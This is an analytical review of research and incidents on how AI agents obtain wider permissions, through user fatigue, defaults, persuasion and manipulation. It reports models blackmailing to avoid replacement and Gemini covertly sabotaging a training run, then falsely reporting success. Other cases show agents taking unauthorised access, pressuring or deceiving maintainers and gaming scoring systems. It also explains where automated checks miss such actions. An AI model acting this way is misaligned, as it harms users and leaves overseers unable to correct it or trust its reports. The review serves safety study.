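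The participants told the assistant to always share their data in 56% of decisions about entertainment but only 22% of those about finance. They were often too protective of their most sensitive data, withholding their Social Security number in 46% of cases where the task required it. Most of the data they overshared sounded harmless, such as the name of an online workspace.

The assistant in this study got the extra data by mistake, without any argument or pressure. An agent that wanted more access than it needed might therefore not have to be very persuasive, because it could add one more item to a list of reasonable requests. The early writers feared that an AI would behave well to win its keepers' trust, but an agent that is just good at its job wins the same trust without planning to.

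### Broad settings are easier than narrow ones

For a user tired of approval prompts, turning them all off takes less work than giving the agent only the access it needs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways to escape approval fatigue. Users can run the agent in a sandbox, which the company calls safe but "high-maintenance" because they have to configure each new capability. They can also turn off every prompt by adding an option of a few words when they start the program.

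Sandboxes also get in the way of legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes that stopped agents from running tests or building programs. When a command fails this way, many agents offer to run it again outside the sandbox. After enough of these offers, some users turn the sandbox off completely. A user of the coding agent Cursor turned off a different safeguard, its protection against deleting files, so that the agent could clear out some duplicates, and it later deleted 90% of the project.

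The prompt itself may offer a broad permission as the quickest way forward. In an example from the same study, a user asks Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex asks for permission to run a long script, and one of the possible answers is "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". A single click would let Codex reuse sed -i, a general command for editing files in place, without asking, even though the user wanted to change only one word. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* warns that such "always allow" options relieve fatigue but silently widen what the agent can do.

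In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions or resources. One respondent wanted to confine agents to chosen folders and tools so they wouldn't have to pay attention all the time. People like this grant wide access partly because they have no convenient way to grant less.

### Defaults, and whether vendors manipulate their users

Someone who never opens the settings gets whatever policy the vendor chose. Zhong and colleagues compared six coding agents and found that these defaults differed widely. The built-in file tools of Codex, OpenCode and Cursor could change files in the project folder without the user's approval, while those of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot needed approval first. Cursor's could also reach files outside the project without approval. Two equally careful people could give their agents very different access by installing different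 products.

A default influences people but doesn't necessarily manipulate them. Researchers call designs that do manipulate people "dark patterns". *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) defines these as interfaces that aim to deceive or manipulate users into doing something that benefits the pattern's owner. Its example is a pop-up that tricks people into giving permissions they would otherwise refuse. *AI Watchdog* (2026) mentions pre-checked boxes and countdown timers, which exploit mental shortcuts to steer people against their own interests.

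By these definitions, an openly stated default that users can easily change is not a dark pattern. A setting that misleads them about their control is a better candidate. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026 and found several problems:

- The Claude chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval". With this setting on, it sometimes approved an action itself, and in one test it created an email draft without asking. Users could not turn this behavior off except by blocking the tool.
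- Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, offered no way to withdraw access to files after the user had granted it in a session. New sessions started without that access, but anyone who reopened the old one found it still in place.
- ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. It could open Gmail there without the approval that ChatGPT required elsewhere.

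Michael and Roesner argue that frequent prompts can create the "appearance" of control while vendors reduce the control users actually have. They also cite a survey of 18 web agents that found deceptive or missing options for withdrawing permission.

The "Needs approval" label was misleading, because anyone who chose it would expect to see a prompt. But Claude explained that it had inferred permission from the user's request, and a draft does little harm until somebody sends it. Nothing in the test shows that Anthropic chose the label to get more access. Careless design could produce the same result, but it wouldn't meet the definition of a dark pattern, which requires an "aim".

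Other choices by the same company suggest that it isn't trying to trick users. The option that turns off every prompt in Claude Code is called "--dangerously-skip-permissions", a name that warns people to think before using it. Anthropic also announced its change of default a week in advance and left users' existing choices in place. It did have a commercial reason to make the change. It reports that business users who adopted the new mode submitted about 25% more code changes. That doesn't mean the company deceived anyone, but it is a reason to examine the design more closely.

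A report by the US non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2026) lists 37 dark patterns that could appear in AI chatbots, including defaults that maximize data collection with little transparency or consent. The list is useful for knowing what to look for, but it doesn't measure how common these patterns are.

Fatigue is the hardest case. Companies know that frequent prompts wear people down, and some put "don't ask again" next to the button for approving once. If a company kept its prompts frequent so that tired users would click the broader option, it would be manipulating them, as would an agent that did the same. Telling users might not help much, since *AI Watchdog* cites research in which people recognized a manipulative design and still reported that it influenced them. But the company may instead have started with frequent prompts out of caution and added the broader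 option to save people trouble. Internal documents could show which explanation is right, as could records of experiments in which a company compared several designs and kept the one that got the most access.

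## Can current models persuade or pressure people in controlled tests?

People approve most of what agents ask for, so an agent rarely has to persuade anyone. The early argument was about a harder case, in which a gatekeeper intends to refuse. It assumed that an AI would be better at influencing the gatekeeper than the gatekeeper would be at resisting. In 2002, Yudkowsky could test this only by playing the AI himself, but researchers can now use real models.

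Most of these experiments measure ability, or what a model can do when told to persuade or deceive. Fewer measure inclination, or what it does without being told to. A model that lies well on request might never lie otherwise. The prediction that AI would manipulate people into giving it power assumes both ability and inclination, because nobody would tell a confined AI to persuade people to release it.

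Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting access. People risk nothing by agreeing with a chatbot about a tax, but they could lose something by giving it their passwords, and they may have a rule against it.

### Changing answers and beliefs

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, with human persuaders who earned money when they succeeded. Of the 1,242 participants, 888 took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a human persuader or the model. The persuader, human or AI, argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

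They chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. The share of correct answers shows how much difference the persuaders made:

| Persuader | Correct when it argued for the right answer | Correct when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |

When Claude argued for a wrong answer, people's accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points, roughly twice as much as when a human did. They still answered correctly more than half the time. A follow-up found that another model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall advantage over humans, though it was better at misleading people.

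Claude's advantage also shrank as the quiz went on. It began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point with each further question, which would leave it about four points ahead by the tenth. The decline came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader barely changed how often they went along with that person. Liu and colleagues conclude that people learned to discount what the AI told them.

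This is encouraging for a gatekeeper who deals with the same AI every day and can check some of its claims. It would help little against Bostrom's treacherous turn, because an AI that told the truth until the decisive moment would leave the gatekeeper no false claims to catch before then.

AI models can strengthen or weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The first of four experiments used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted conspiracies just as readily and was nearly as effective. Participants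 rated the model as more informative when it promoted the theory than when it debunked it.

The effect was easy to reduce. Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points. A second conversation that corrected the false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracies. However, a correction may come too late for a gatekeeper who has already given an AI a password because it lied.

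Early writers expected an AI to succeed by working out what its gatekeeper knew and wanted. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model needs to do this. A persuader had to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals, in scenarios that included AI policy. The persuader knew everything about the proposals and the target knew only part, so the persuader had to reveal some facts and withhold others to win. When the target was a purely rational computer program, OpenAI's o3 did very well if it was given the target's values and knowledge. If it had to discover them by asking questions, it did no better than chance, while human persuaders did moderately well.

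With human targets, o3 beat the human persuaders, although the difference was clearly significant only when o3 could see what the target knew and valued. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 relied on rhetoric that works on people in general. If so, an AI could be persuasive without understanding its gatekeeper very well, but such rhetoric might still fail on a particular person who is determined to refuse.

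All of these experiments used models that are now at least a generation old. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has more recent evidence. Its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) draws on dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants and reports that AI can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. Some of the studies measured actions. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) describes one such study, of 14,779 UK adults, in which a conversation of about ten minutes raised the share who signed a real petition from about 21% to about 40%.

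That is a large effect on real behavior, but signing a petition is easy and carries little risk. Linch (2026) argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that AI probably does not yet have the same advantage outside the laboratory, and that researchers understand its persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. One obvious difference is that researchers pay participants to have the conversation, while a gatekeeper can end the chat at any time.

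### Getting access to someone's files

Only one of the human trials, *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), asked people to decide what an AI could access. 120 people recruited online each made decisions in four scenarios with an AI's help. In two of the four, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal. In one scenario, a coding agent helped set up a website. Its hidden goal was to get permission to read and change everything in the user's home directory, the folder that normally holds all of a person's own files. It pursued this goal through a series of yes-or-no requests.

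Across the four scenarios, the AI with a hidden goal got participants to make the target decision 65.4% of the time. For half the participants, a second, weaker model monitored the conversation and privately warned them when it detected manipulation, but it could not block anything. The success rate in this group was 30.4%. In the home-directory scenario, the reduction was 39 percentage points.

The warnings also made people warier of honest agents, whose success rate fell by 8.6 points. In the file scenario, though, this wariness was sometimes useful because it led people to apply least privilege. When the second model warned them about an honest agent that wanted to read a folder, they typically offered to upload particular files or paste in the text instead.

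The AI-box experiment forbade the gatekeeper to consult anyone, so it could not show how much a little advice would help. Here, advice seems to help a lot, even when the adviser is an AI less capable than the one it is watching. If the two AIs do not cooperate, this result weakens the early argument, which compared the AI's skill with the resistance of a person acting alone.

The trial is weaker evidence of how much access the manipulation gained, because Wachowiak and colleagues had no group in which an agent asked for the home directory without manipulation. Wu, Yang and colleagues had already found that people often share data they know is unnecessary when an assistant simply includes it in a request, so some participants might have given away the home directory anyway. The files were also imaginary, and only about 60 people faced the manipulative coding agent, half of them with a second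 model to warn them.

Giving the AI a profile of the user's personality and knowledge made no measurable difference to its success. In the file scenario, success rates with and without a profile differed by 0.2 points. The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect, but it doesn't support the idea that an AI gains much from tailoring its approach to the gatekeeper.

### Do models manipulate people without being told to?

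In all of these experiments, researchers told the model which result to aim for. Researchers at Google DeepMind also varied whether they told it to manipulate people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with Gemini 3 Pro, or read information cards that favored one side. Two versions of the model had the same kind of covert goal. Researchers instructed one to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear and false urgency, and the other not to deceive anyone.

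In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained at least one manipulative technique, compared with 8.8% of the second version's, so the model sometimes used these techniques without being told to. This only partly tests the model's inclination to manipulate, because it was still told to persuade people and hide its goal.

More manipulation did not always make the model more persuasive. On public policy, both versions were more effective than the cards, with no significant difference between them, even though one used manipulative techniques over three times as often. In the investment and health studies, explicit instructions to manipulate did make the model more effective on some measures. An AI seeking wider access might therefore do about as well with ordinary arguments in some situations, and a test that looked only for manipulative messages would then miss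 much of its influence.

The best-known tests of whether models are inclined to influence people did not instruct them to do so. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) tested models as agents in simulated companies. In the blackmail scenario, the model learned that it was about to be replaced and that a person responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless the person called off the replacement. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

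These rates show that a model can turn to coercion on its own, but they are a poor guide to how often it would do so in practice. Anthropic's researchers had given the models a secret, a threat to respond to and a way to send the message. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison, models resorted to such behavior when it "was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals". An agent in real use would usually have other options.

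The blackmail scenario also doesn't test whether a model can successfully pressure real people, because the victim was fictional. Nobody knows how many people would have given in rather than report the threat and shut the system down. The model was trying to keep its position, not to get new permissions, although a similar threat could serve either purpose.

Newer Claude models no longer do this. heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that, according to the company, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the evaluation. Anthropic blamed the original behavior on internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes its work on the problem. This shows that training can change a model's inclinations. But a developer can work on a failure it knows about, so a perfect score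 on a familiar test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for such situations and found several. In one simulation, the model was the main research agent on a project at an AI company. The project lead had overruled its objection to a planned training run and restricted its permission to post messages. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the run in 19 of 20 trials, 11 of them secretly. In one trial, it replaced a data file so that the training would do nothing, then reported that the run had succeeded. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never did so in 200 trials, though they often intervened openly.

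Here the model's arguments had failed and its permissions had been reduced. In the trial that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, Gemini reasoned that open resistance would alert the team. It used the access it still had and deceived the team about the result, rather than trying to trick the project lead into restoring its permissions. Someone watching only for manipulative requests would have missed this.

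The researchers warn that they were searching for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so the rates are not a fair comparison of the models. Gemini also mentioned in 12 of its 20 trials that it might be in a test. When a scenario looks like a test, a model may behave better than usual, or may treat the scenario as a story in which sabotage is expected.

A model has also tried to manipulate someone outside a simulation. AISI reports that in the summer of 2026, a model that was supposed to be solving a cybersecurity challenge used social engineering to try to get the human maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

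### When the gatekeeper is another AI

Companies now use AI systems to control access, as in Codex's Auto-review. Experiments in which one model tries to influence another are therefore relevant to how some real permissions are granted, though they provide little evidence about people.

*I Want to Break Free!* (Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test in which one model played a prisoner and another played a guard. The prisoner's goal was either an extra hour in the yard or escape. Only three of the five models kept to their roles reliably enough to analyze. Prisoners won the extra hour in 23% to 65% of conversations, depending on the model, but escaped in only about 3% to 7%. When the goal was escape, they often didn't try to persuade the guard; with Llama 3, they didn't try in 90.9% of cases.

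The guards gave up small things much more easily than large ones, as one would hope of a gatekeeper. But the models were weak by today's standards and were role-playing a familiar kind of story, so their reluctance to attempt an escape is not good evidence of what current agents are inclined to do.

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, used more realistic tasks and recent models. One agent asked another to approve something that it should have rejected, such as computer code with a security flaw or a plan that broke a privacy policy. The researchers told the first agent to use honest persuasion, deception or coercion. On average, compared with an agent that had no such instruction, the approval rate rose by:

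- 31 percentage points with deception
- 19 points with persuasion
- 6 points with coercion

Part of the increase came from persistence. An agent instructed to influence the reviewer could keep arguing after a refusal, while the comparison ended at the reviewer's first decision. Making an AI gatekeeper's first refusal final would remove this advantage. The large effect of deception also suggests that a reviewer should check facts independently rather than rely on the agent requesting approval.

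An AI can also exceed its authority because another AI reminds it of a promise. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) tested an agent that had agreed to help prepare a document but had no permission to publish it. A second agent, instructed to mislead the first, proposed publication. The first agent requested the unauthorized action in 26 of 60 trials (43.3%), and in 58 of 60 (96.7%) when the second agent also appealed to the earlier agreement.

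In a related test, a claim of authority made no difference, but only because the agent, a small model that was already bad at respecting limits, made an unauthorized request every time, with or without the claim. The requests did not widen its permissions, because a separate program checked each one against what the user had allowed and refused it. An AI gatekeeper backed by fixed rules like these is much harder to get past by persuasion than one that makes the final decision itself.

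Wachowiak and colleagues simulated the original AI-box situation, in which a confined AI tries to persuade a safety operator to give it unrestricted internet access, with another model playing the operator. This was one of 14 scenarios in which strong models tried to achieve a hidden goal. They succeeded in 34.7% of conversations overall, but the rate varied from below 10% to above 90% depending on the scenario and the models. When the researchers compared simulated and human decisions in the same scenarios, they found no single model was a good stand-in for people. The simulation is useful for testing safeguards, but it doesn't show what a human operator would do.

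### A trial with a real gatekeeper

No published trial appears to have measured how often an AI can persuade people to expand its permissions on a system they really use. The home-directory scenario involved a decision about access, but the files were imaginary. The petition study involved real actions, but none that gave an AI access, and the blackmail tests had no human targets.

A better trial would recruit people who already use an agent for their own work and randomly assign them to four groups. In every group, the agent would have enough access for its tasks, and users could give it more at any time.

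| Group | What the agent does | What the group would measure |
|---|---|---|
| No request | Works without mentioning access | How often people widen access unprompted |
| Open request | Asks for more access and admits that it can manage without it | The effect of simply asking |
| Instructed manipulation | Tries to get the same access by any argument, true or false | Ability, when compared with the open request |
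| Goal only | Has a task that wider access would make easier, with no advice on how to get it | Inclination, from how often it deceives or pressures the user |

The researchers could record each time a participant granted access without giving that access to the agent, much as Anthropic made its planted command harmless to approve. Participants would have to consent in advance to the agent possibly misleading them, which would make some of them more suspicious than usual. If 40% of people agreed to the open request, the trial would need about 390 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 50% when the agent used manipulation.

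The trial should also last for weeks. The quiz takers became more resistant to Claude as they caught it being wrong, but people who answer many approval prompts seem to become less careful, and a single session can't show which effect would be stronger. Some participants should be administrators whose job is to refuse unnecessary access. The early argument was about people like them, so a trial limited to ordinary users could find a high success rate without testing that argument.

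## What do deployed agents do when they lack the access they need?

Deployed agents regularly get stuck because a login fails, a command is blocked or a person says no. They can then ask for what they need, argue or apply pressure, or try to get in without asking. The evidence on requests comes from a large sample, but there are only a handful of cases of pressure, and most known examples of agents taking access are incidents that companies chose to publish.

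### Open requests

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic examined 500,000 completed turns in interactive Claude Code sessions to find out why Claude stops by itself. Claude read each pause along with the rest of the session and grouped similar reasons together:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer the user a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
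| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials, tokens or access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% |

The model itself initiated these stops, turning to the user, whereas the surrounding program issues approval prompts automatically. About one in eight happened because the model lacked access. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

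Agents ask partly because they are trained to. In its account of how it makes agents trustworthy, Anthropic says it puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces pausing rather than assuming. Agents from companies that train their models differently may ask less.

The percentages are shares of the times agents stopped, so they don't show how often an agent lacked access and did something else, such as finding another password and continuing to work.

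The study also doesn't show whether Claude's requests were accurate. The label "missing credentials" records only what Claude asked for, so it would apply whether an agent truthfully reported a failed login, invented the error, or asked for an administrator's password when a read-only login would do. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's staff could not read the sessions to check, and the study doesn't report how many users agreed to the requests. The study is good evidence that open requests are routine, but it can't rule out that a few of them were manipulative.

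### LaMDA and GPT-4o

The best-known case of a chatbot winning over an insider predates today's agents. In 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine was testing the company's chatbot LaMDA for bias and came to think that it was probably sentient. *The Curious Case of LaMDA, the AI that Claimed to Be Sentient* (Story, 2022) reports that Lemoine said LaMDA wanted researchers to get its consent before experimenting on it.

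In TechTarget's interview *Ex-Google engineer Blake Lemoine discusses sentient AI*, Lemoine says that he did as LaMDA wished and asked for its consent before every later experiment, and that LaMDA always gave it. He also invited a lawyer to his home, and the lawyer talked with LaMDA and took it on as a client. *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022) reports that Lemoine said LaMDA had asked him to find a lawyer.

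LaMDA's requests were for a say in how Google treated it, not for access to files, accounts or the internet. Lemoine agreed to them, but he had no authority to grant them on Google's behalf. Google called his claims "wholly unfounded", put him on leave and then fired him for breaking its employment and data security policies.

The transcript in *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022) contains strong appeals to sympathy. LaMDA said it had a deep fear of being turned off and did not want to be "an expendable tool". When Lemoine told it that his colleagues would treat it well once they understood it was a person, LaMDA asked him to promise. Some of its claims were plainly false, such as that it enjoyed spending time with its family, and Lemoine himself pointed out that it described things it had never done.

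But Lemoine had raised the subject by telling LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient. In a statement quoted by The Conversation, Google said LaMDA tends to go along with leading questions. This tendency explains the transcript at least as well as a plan to recruit Lemoine would. LaMDA influenced him with false statements, but there is little sign that it was pursuing a goal.

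Google also said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA and nobody else had made such claims, according to Michigan Public (2022). This suggests that most of them were not persuaded. But a boxed AI would need to persuade only one person if any one of several hundred could let it out.

Users' campaigns to keep GPT-4o are a weaker example. When OpenAI replaced that model in ChatGPT in August 2025, users who missed it protested, and the company brought it back for paying customers. The model stayed in use longer but gained no new access. The episode shows that people can become attached enough to a model to defend it, which might matter if a company needed to shut one down quickly. But people also campaign to save television series they like, and users' attachment to GPT-4o is not evidence that the model tried to cause it.

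### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small change to speed up Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, rejected the change. The agent then put public pressure on him, replying with a link to a blog post it had written that accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

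*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's series of posts about the case, describes the attack as an attempt to shame a maintainer into accepting the code. The agent was not seeking wider permissions for itself, but Shambaugh was still guarding something valuable, because any code accepted into Matplotlib will run on many computers.

The pressure failed. Matplotlib requires a human to take part in any new contribution, and the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners to learn from. They later decided the improvement wasn't worth making anyway. The agent did better with bystanders. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took its side, generally where someone had linked directly to its post. That is one person's impression, but it suggests an agent might turn other people against a gatekeeper it can't persuade.

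It isn't certain that the agent acted alone. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared, and said they usually answered the agent's messages with a few words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". Activity records that Shambaugh collected show that the agent worked for 59 hours without a long break and published the post eight hours into that stretch.

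Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. Nobody has verified the operator's account. The activity records are good evidence that software was doing the work, but they don't rule out a short instruction from the operator.

Even if the agent acted alone, its setup encouraged this kind of response. The file that defined its personality included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Call things out", and the operator had told it to blog frequently about its work. The agent could edit the file itself, and the operator did not know when "Don't stand down" had appeared. An angry blog post was therefore close to what its instructions called for, and may have been retaliation rather than a plan to get the code accepted. The agent later apologized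 and made no other attacks.

The case fits the early prediction in one respect, because an agent apparently responded to a human's refusal with pressure and false claims. It also fits the rival prediction, because the operator found approval requests tiresome and let the agent publish anything without asking.

### An attempt to deceive a maintainer during a test

The AISI case mentioned earlier, in which a model tried to get an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code, is closer to what the early writers predicted. The maintainer was a real person outside the test, and such code could give an agent access to computers it isn't authorized to use.

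The attempt appears to come from a group of 122 test runs that AISI reviewed. In ten of them, AISI found 19 cases of agents acting beyond the limits of the test. Seventeen involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent in late July 2026, so they are closer to one serious incident than to 19 separate ones.

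AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cybersecurity filters to see what the models could do, according to Scientific American, and some of the instructions contained mistakes. Customers would not normally use a model under those conditions. However, some agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended, so the faulty setup doesn't fully explain their behavior. The incident shows that a current model will sometimes try to deceive a human gatekeeper without being told to, but not how often this happens in ordinary work.

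### Taking access without asking

An agent with a broad enough set of tools may not need to persuade anyone to get access. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching the computer's settings and configuration files for other credentials that might work. It could have asked for the right credential, as agents did in 12% of stops. The credentials it searched for could have been issued for a different job, so Anthropic designed Claude Code's auto mode to block such searches.

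Anthropic describes another internal case, in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information and it chose a role with full administrative control over the whole cloud account. The automated check blocked this because the role went beyond the request. Anthropic doesn't say who would have received the access, so Claude may not have been expanding its own power. It may have just picked a role that was sure to include what the task needed, as a hurried human administrator might.

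In a third incident, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In each case the agent was trying to finish its work and ignored a limit that a careful employee would have respected. Anthropic calls this "overeager" behavior. None of the agents deceived anyone, as far as the descriptions show.

It is hard to say how common such attempts are. Anthropic's test set of real overeager actions contains only 52, gathered from sessions where an employee refused the action or a later review flagged it. At the payroll company Gusto, the automated check blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions, but many of those blocks could be false alarms. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session with 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one false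 alarm.

### Phone agents that click "allow"

Some agents can approve permission requests themselves. An agent that operates a phone sees the same pop-ups as the phone's owner, including requests to let an app use the microphone or read the contacts. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested how four models respond to such pop-ups. The researchers gave the models 67 ordinary tasks in five Android apps and inserted an artificial permission pop-up at the third step. They ran each task with four different pop-ups, one for a permission the task needed and three for permissions it didn't.

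For example, while the agent was setting an alarm, the clock app might ask to use the microphone so that the user could stop alarms by voice. The agent could refuse and still set the alarm. The researchers also repeated the test after adding a reminder to ask whether the current task really required the permission:

| Model | Needed permissions granted | Unneeded permissions granted | Needed, with reminder | Unneeded, with reminder |
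|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 69.2% | 94.0% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 95.5% | 56.1% | 92.6% | 18.2% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 74.2% | 26.8% | 68.2% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5 | 67.6% | 25.6% | 34.9% | 2.6% |

Without the reminder, every model granted at least a quarter of the permissions it should have refused or referred to the user. The reminder greatly reduced these grants for Gemini and Qwen, with little loss of needed permissions, but it made GPT-5 refuse most of the permissions it needed. Stricter instructions nearly eliminated unneeded grants for all four models, but also cut the share of needed permissions granted to between 16% and 53%.

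During a calendar task, the models granted a permission in 26 of 32 trials when the calendar app appeared to be asking, but in none of 32 when the same request came from a music app. They seem to have judged the request more by whether it appeared to fit the task than by whether the task needed it. Wu, Yang and colleagues found a similar weakness in people, who overshared data mostly when it sounded harmless.

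The new access goes to the app rather than to the agent, so the AI is not gaining power for itself. But the agent is acting as the gatekeeper by deciding whether to grant access, and the phone's owner may never learn that there was a decision to make. The pop-ups were artificial and there were few apps, so the percentages are a poor guide to what happens on real phones.

### Did the agents have goals of their own?

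In March 2026, Anthropic listed four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, an attacker has planted instructions, or it is pursuing a goal of its own. The company wrote of the last reason, "We don't currently see this in practice". Several later reports give more cause for concern than that statement suggests.

METR collected incidents for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and has kept adding to them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* now lists 44 cases of agents acting clearly against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 involved both overreach, which includes acquiring resources the agent was not meant to have, and deception, which includes lying to users (METR, 2026). Of the 44 cases, 21 come from Anthropic's published reports on its own models,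 and 20 of those 21 concern models newer than Opus 4.6, the model discussed in the March post.

An agent that exceeds its limits and then hides it is more than overeager, because it knows enough about what its user wants to conceal that it did something else. But it may still be trying to complete its assigned task, or to appear to have completed it. After incidents in summer 2026, Scientific American wrote that agents "need no independent agenda to cause damage". In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept cheated answers.

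Anthropic's statement could therefore be accurate and still give little protection against what the early writers feared. Their argument also applies to an AI with an assigned goal, such as passing a test, if wider access would help. They also argued that the AI would get that access by manipulating a person, but the field evidence doesn't show this. Most of the agents that overreached bypassed people instead.

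### Would anyone notice manipulation?

The shortage of known cases is reassuring only if someone would have noticed any others. The broadest search so far, *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), relied on 183,420 transcripts that users posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026, mostly as screenshots or links to chats. It found 698 incidents of "scheming-related" behavior, a broad category that covers open disobedience as well as the covert pursuit of unwanted goals. Some agents lied to users or got around safeguards. One post described Claude Opus lying to Gemini because Gemini was refusing to transcribe a video. This is a small example of an AI deceiving a gatekeeper, though the gatekeeper was another AI.

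Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, which suggests that growing interest in the subject doesn't explain the whole increase. Growing use might explain much of the rest, since the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026 alone. The method finds only incidents that users recognize and choose to post, so it would miss a case where someone believed an agent's lie and gave it a password.

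Automated checks have a different weakness. The one in Claude Code's auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not what the agent writes. Anthropic left out the agent's writing so that the agent can't talk the check into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. But if an agent lied to its user and the user replied "go ahead", the check would treat that reply as evidence of authorization without having access to the lie. Anthropic has since added a category of actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, that the check is meant to block even when the user asks for them.

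Even without any deception, the check missed 17% of the 52 overeager actions, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but mistakenly treated the action as approved by the user.

Reviewers have a better chance of catching this behavior if they have full logs. METR says none of the agents in its 44 incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. It also warns that companies may have missed or not reported worse cases. Five of the agents took steps that could have fooled a user even on a closer look, so a reviewer would need a record of what the agent did as well as the agent's own account. For example, if an agent says its read-only login failed, the reviewer can check the log to see whether it ever tried to log in.

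Reviewers could check a random sample of access requests this way. If they examined 3,000 and found no false statements, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than one request in 1,000 contained one. Misleading omissions would be harder to find, because reviewers would have to understand the task well enough to tell that narrower access would have worked. Sorting requests by topic, as Anthropic did with its 500,000 turns, would not find false statements or misleading omissions.

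People persuaded by an AI are also unlikely to warn others about it. Lemoine published his conversations with LaMDA because he believed its answers, which Google disputed.

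## What harm has followed from broad access, and which safeguards reduce it?

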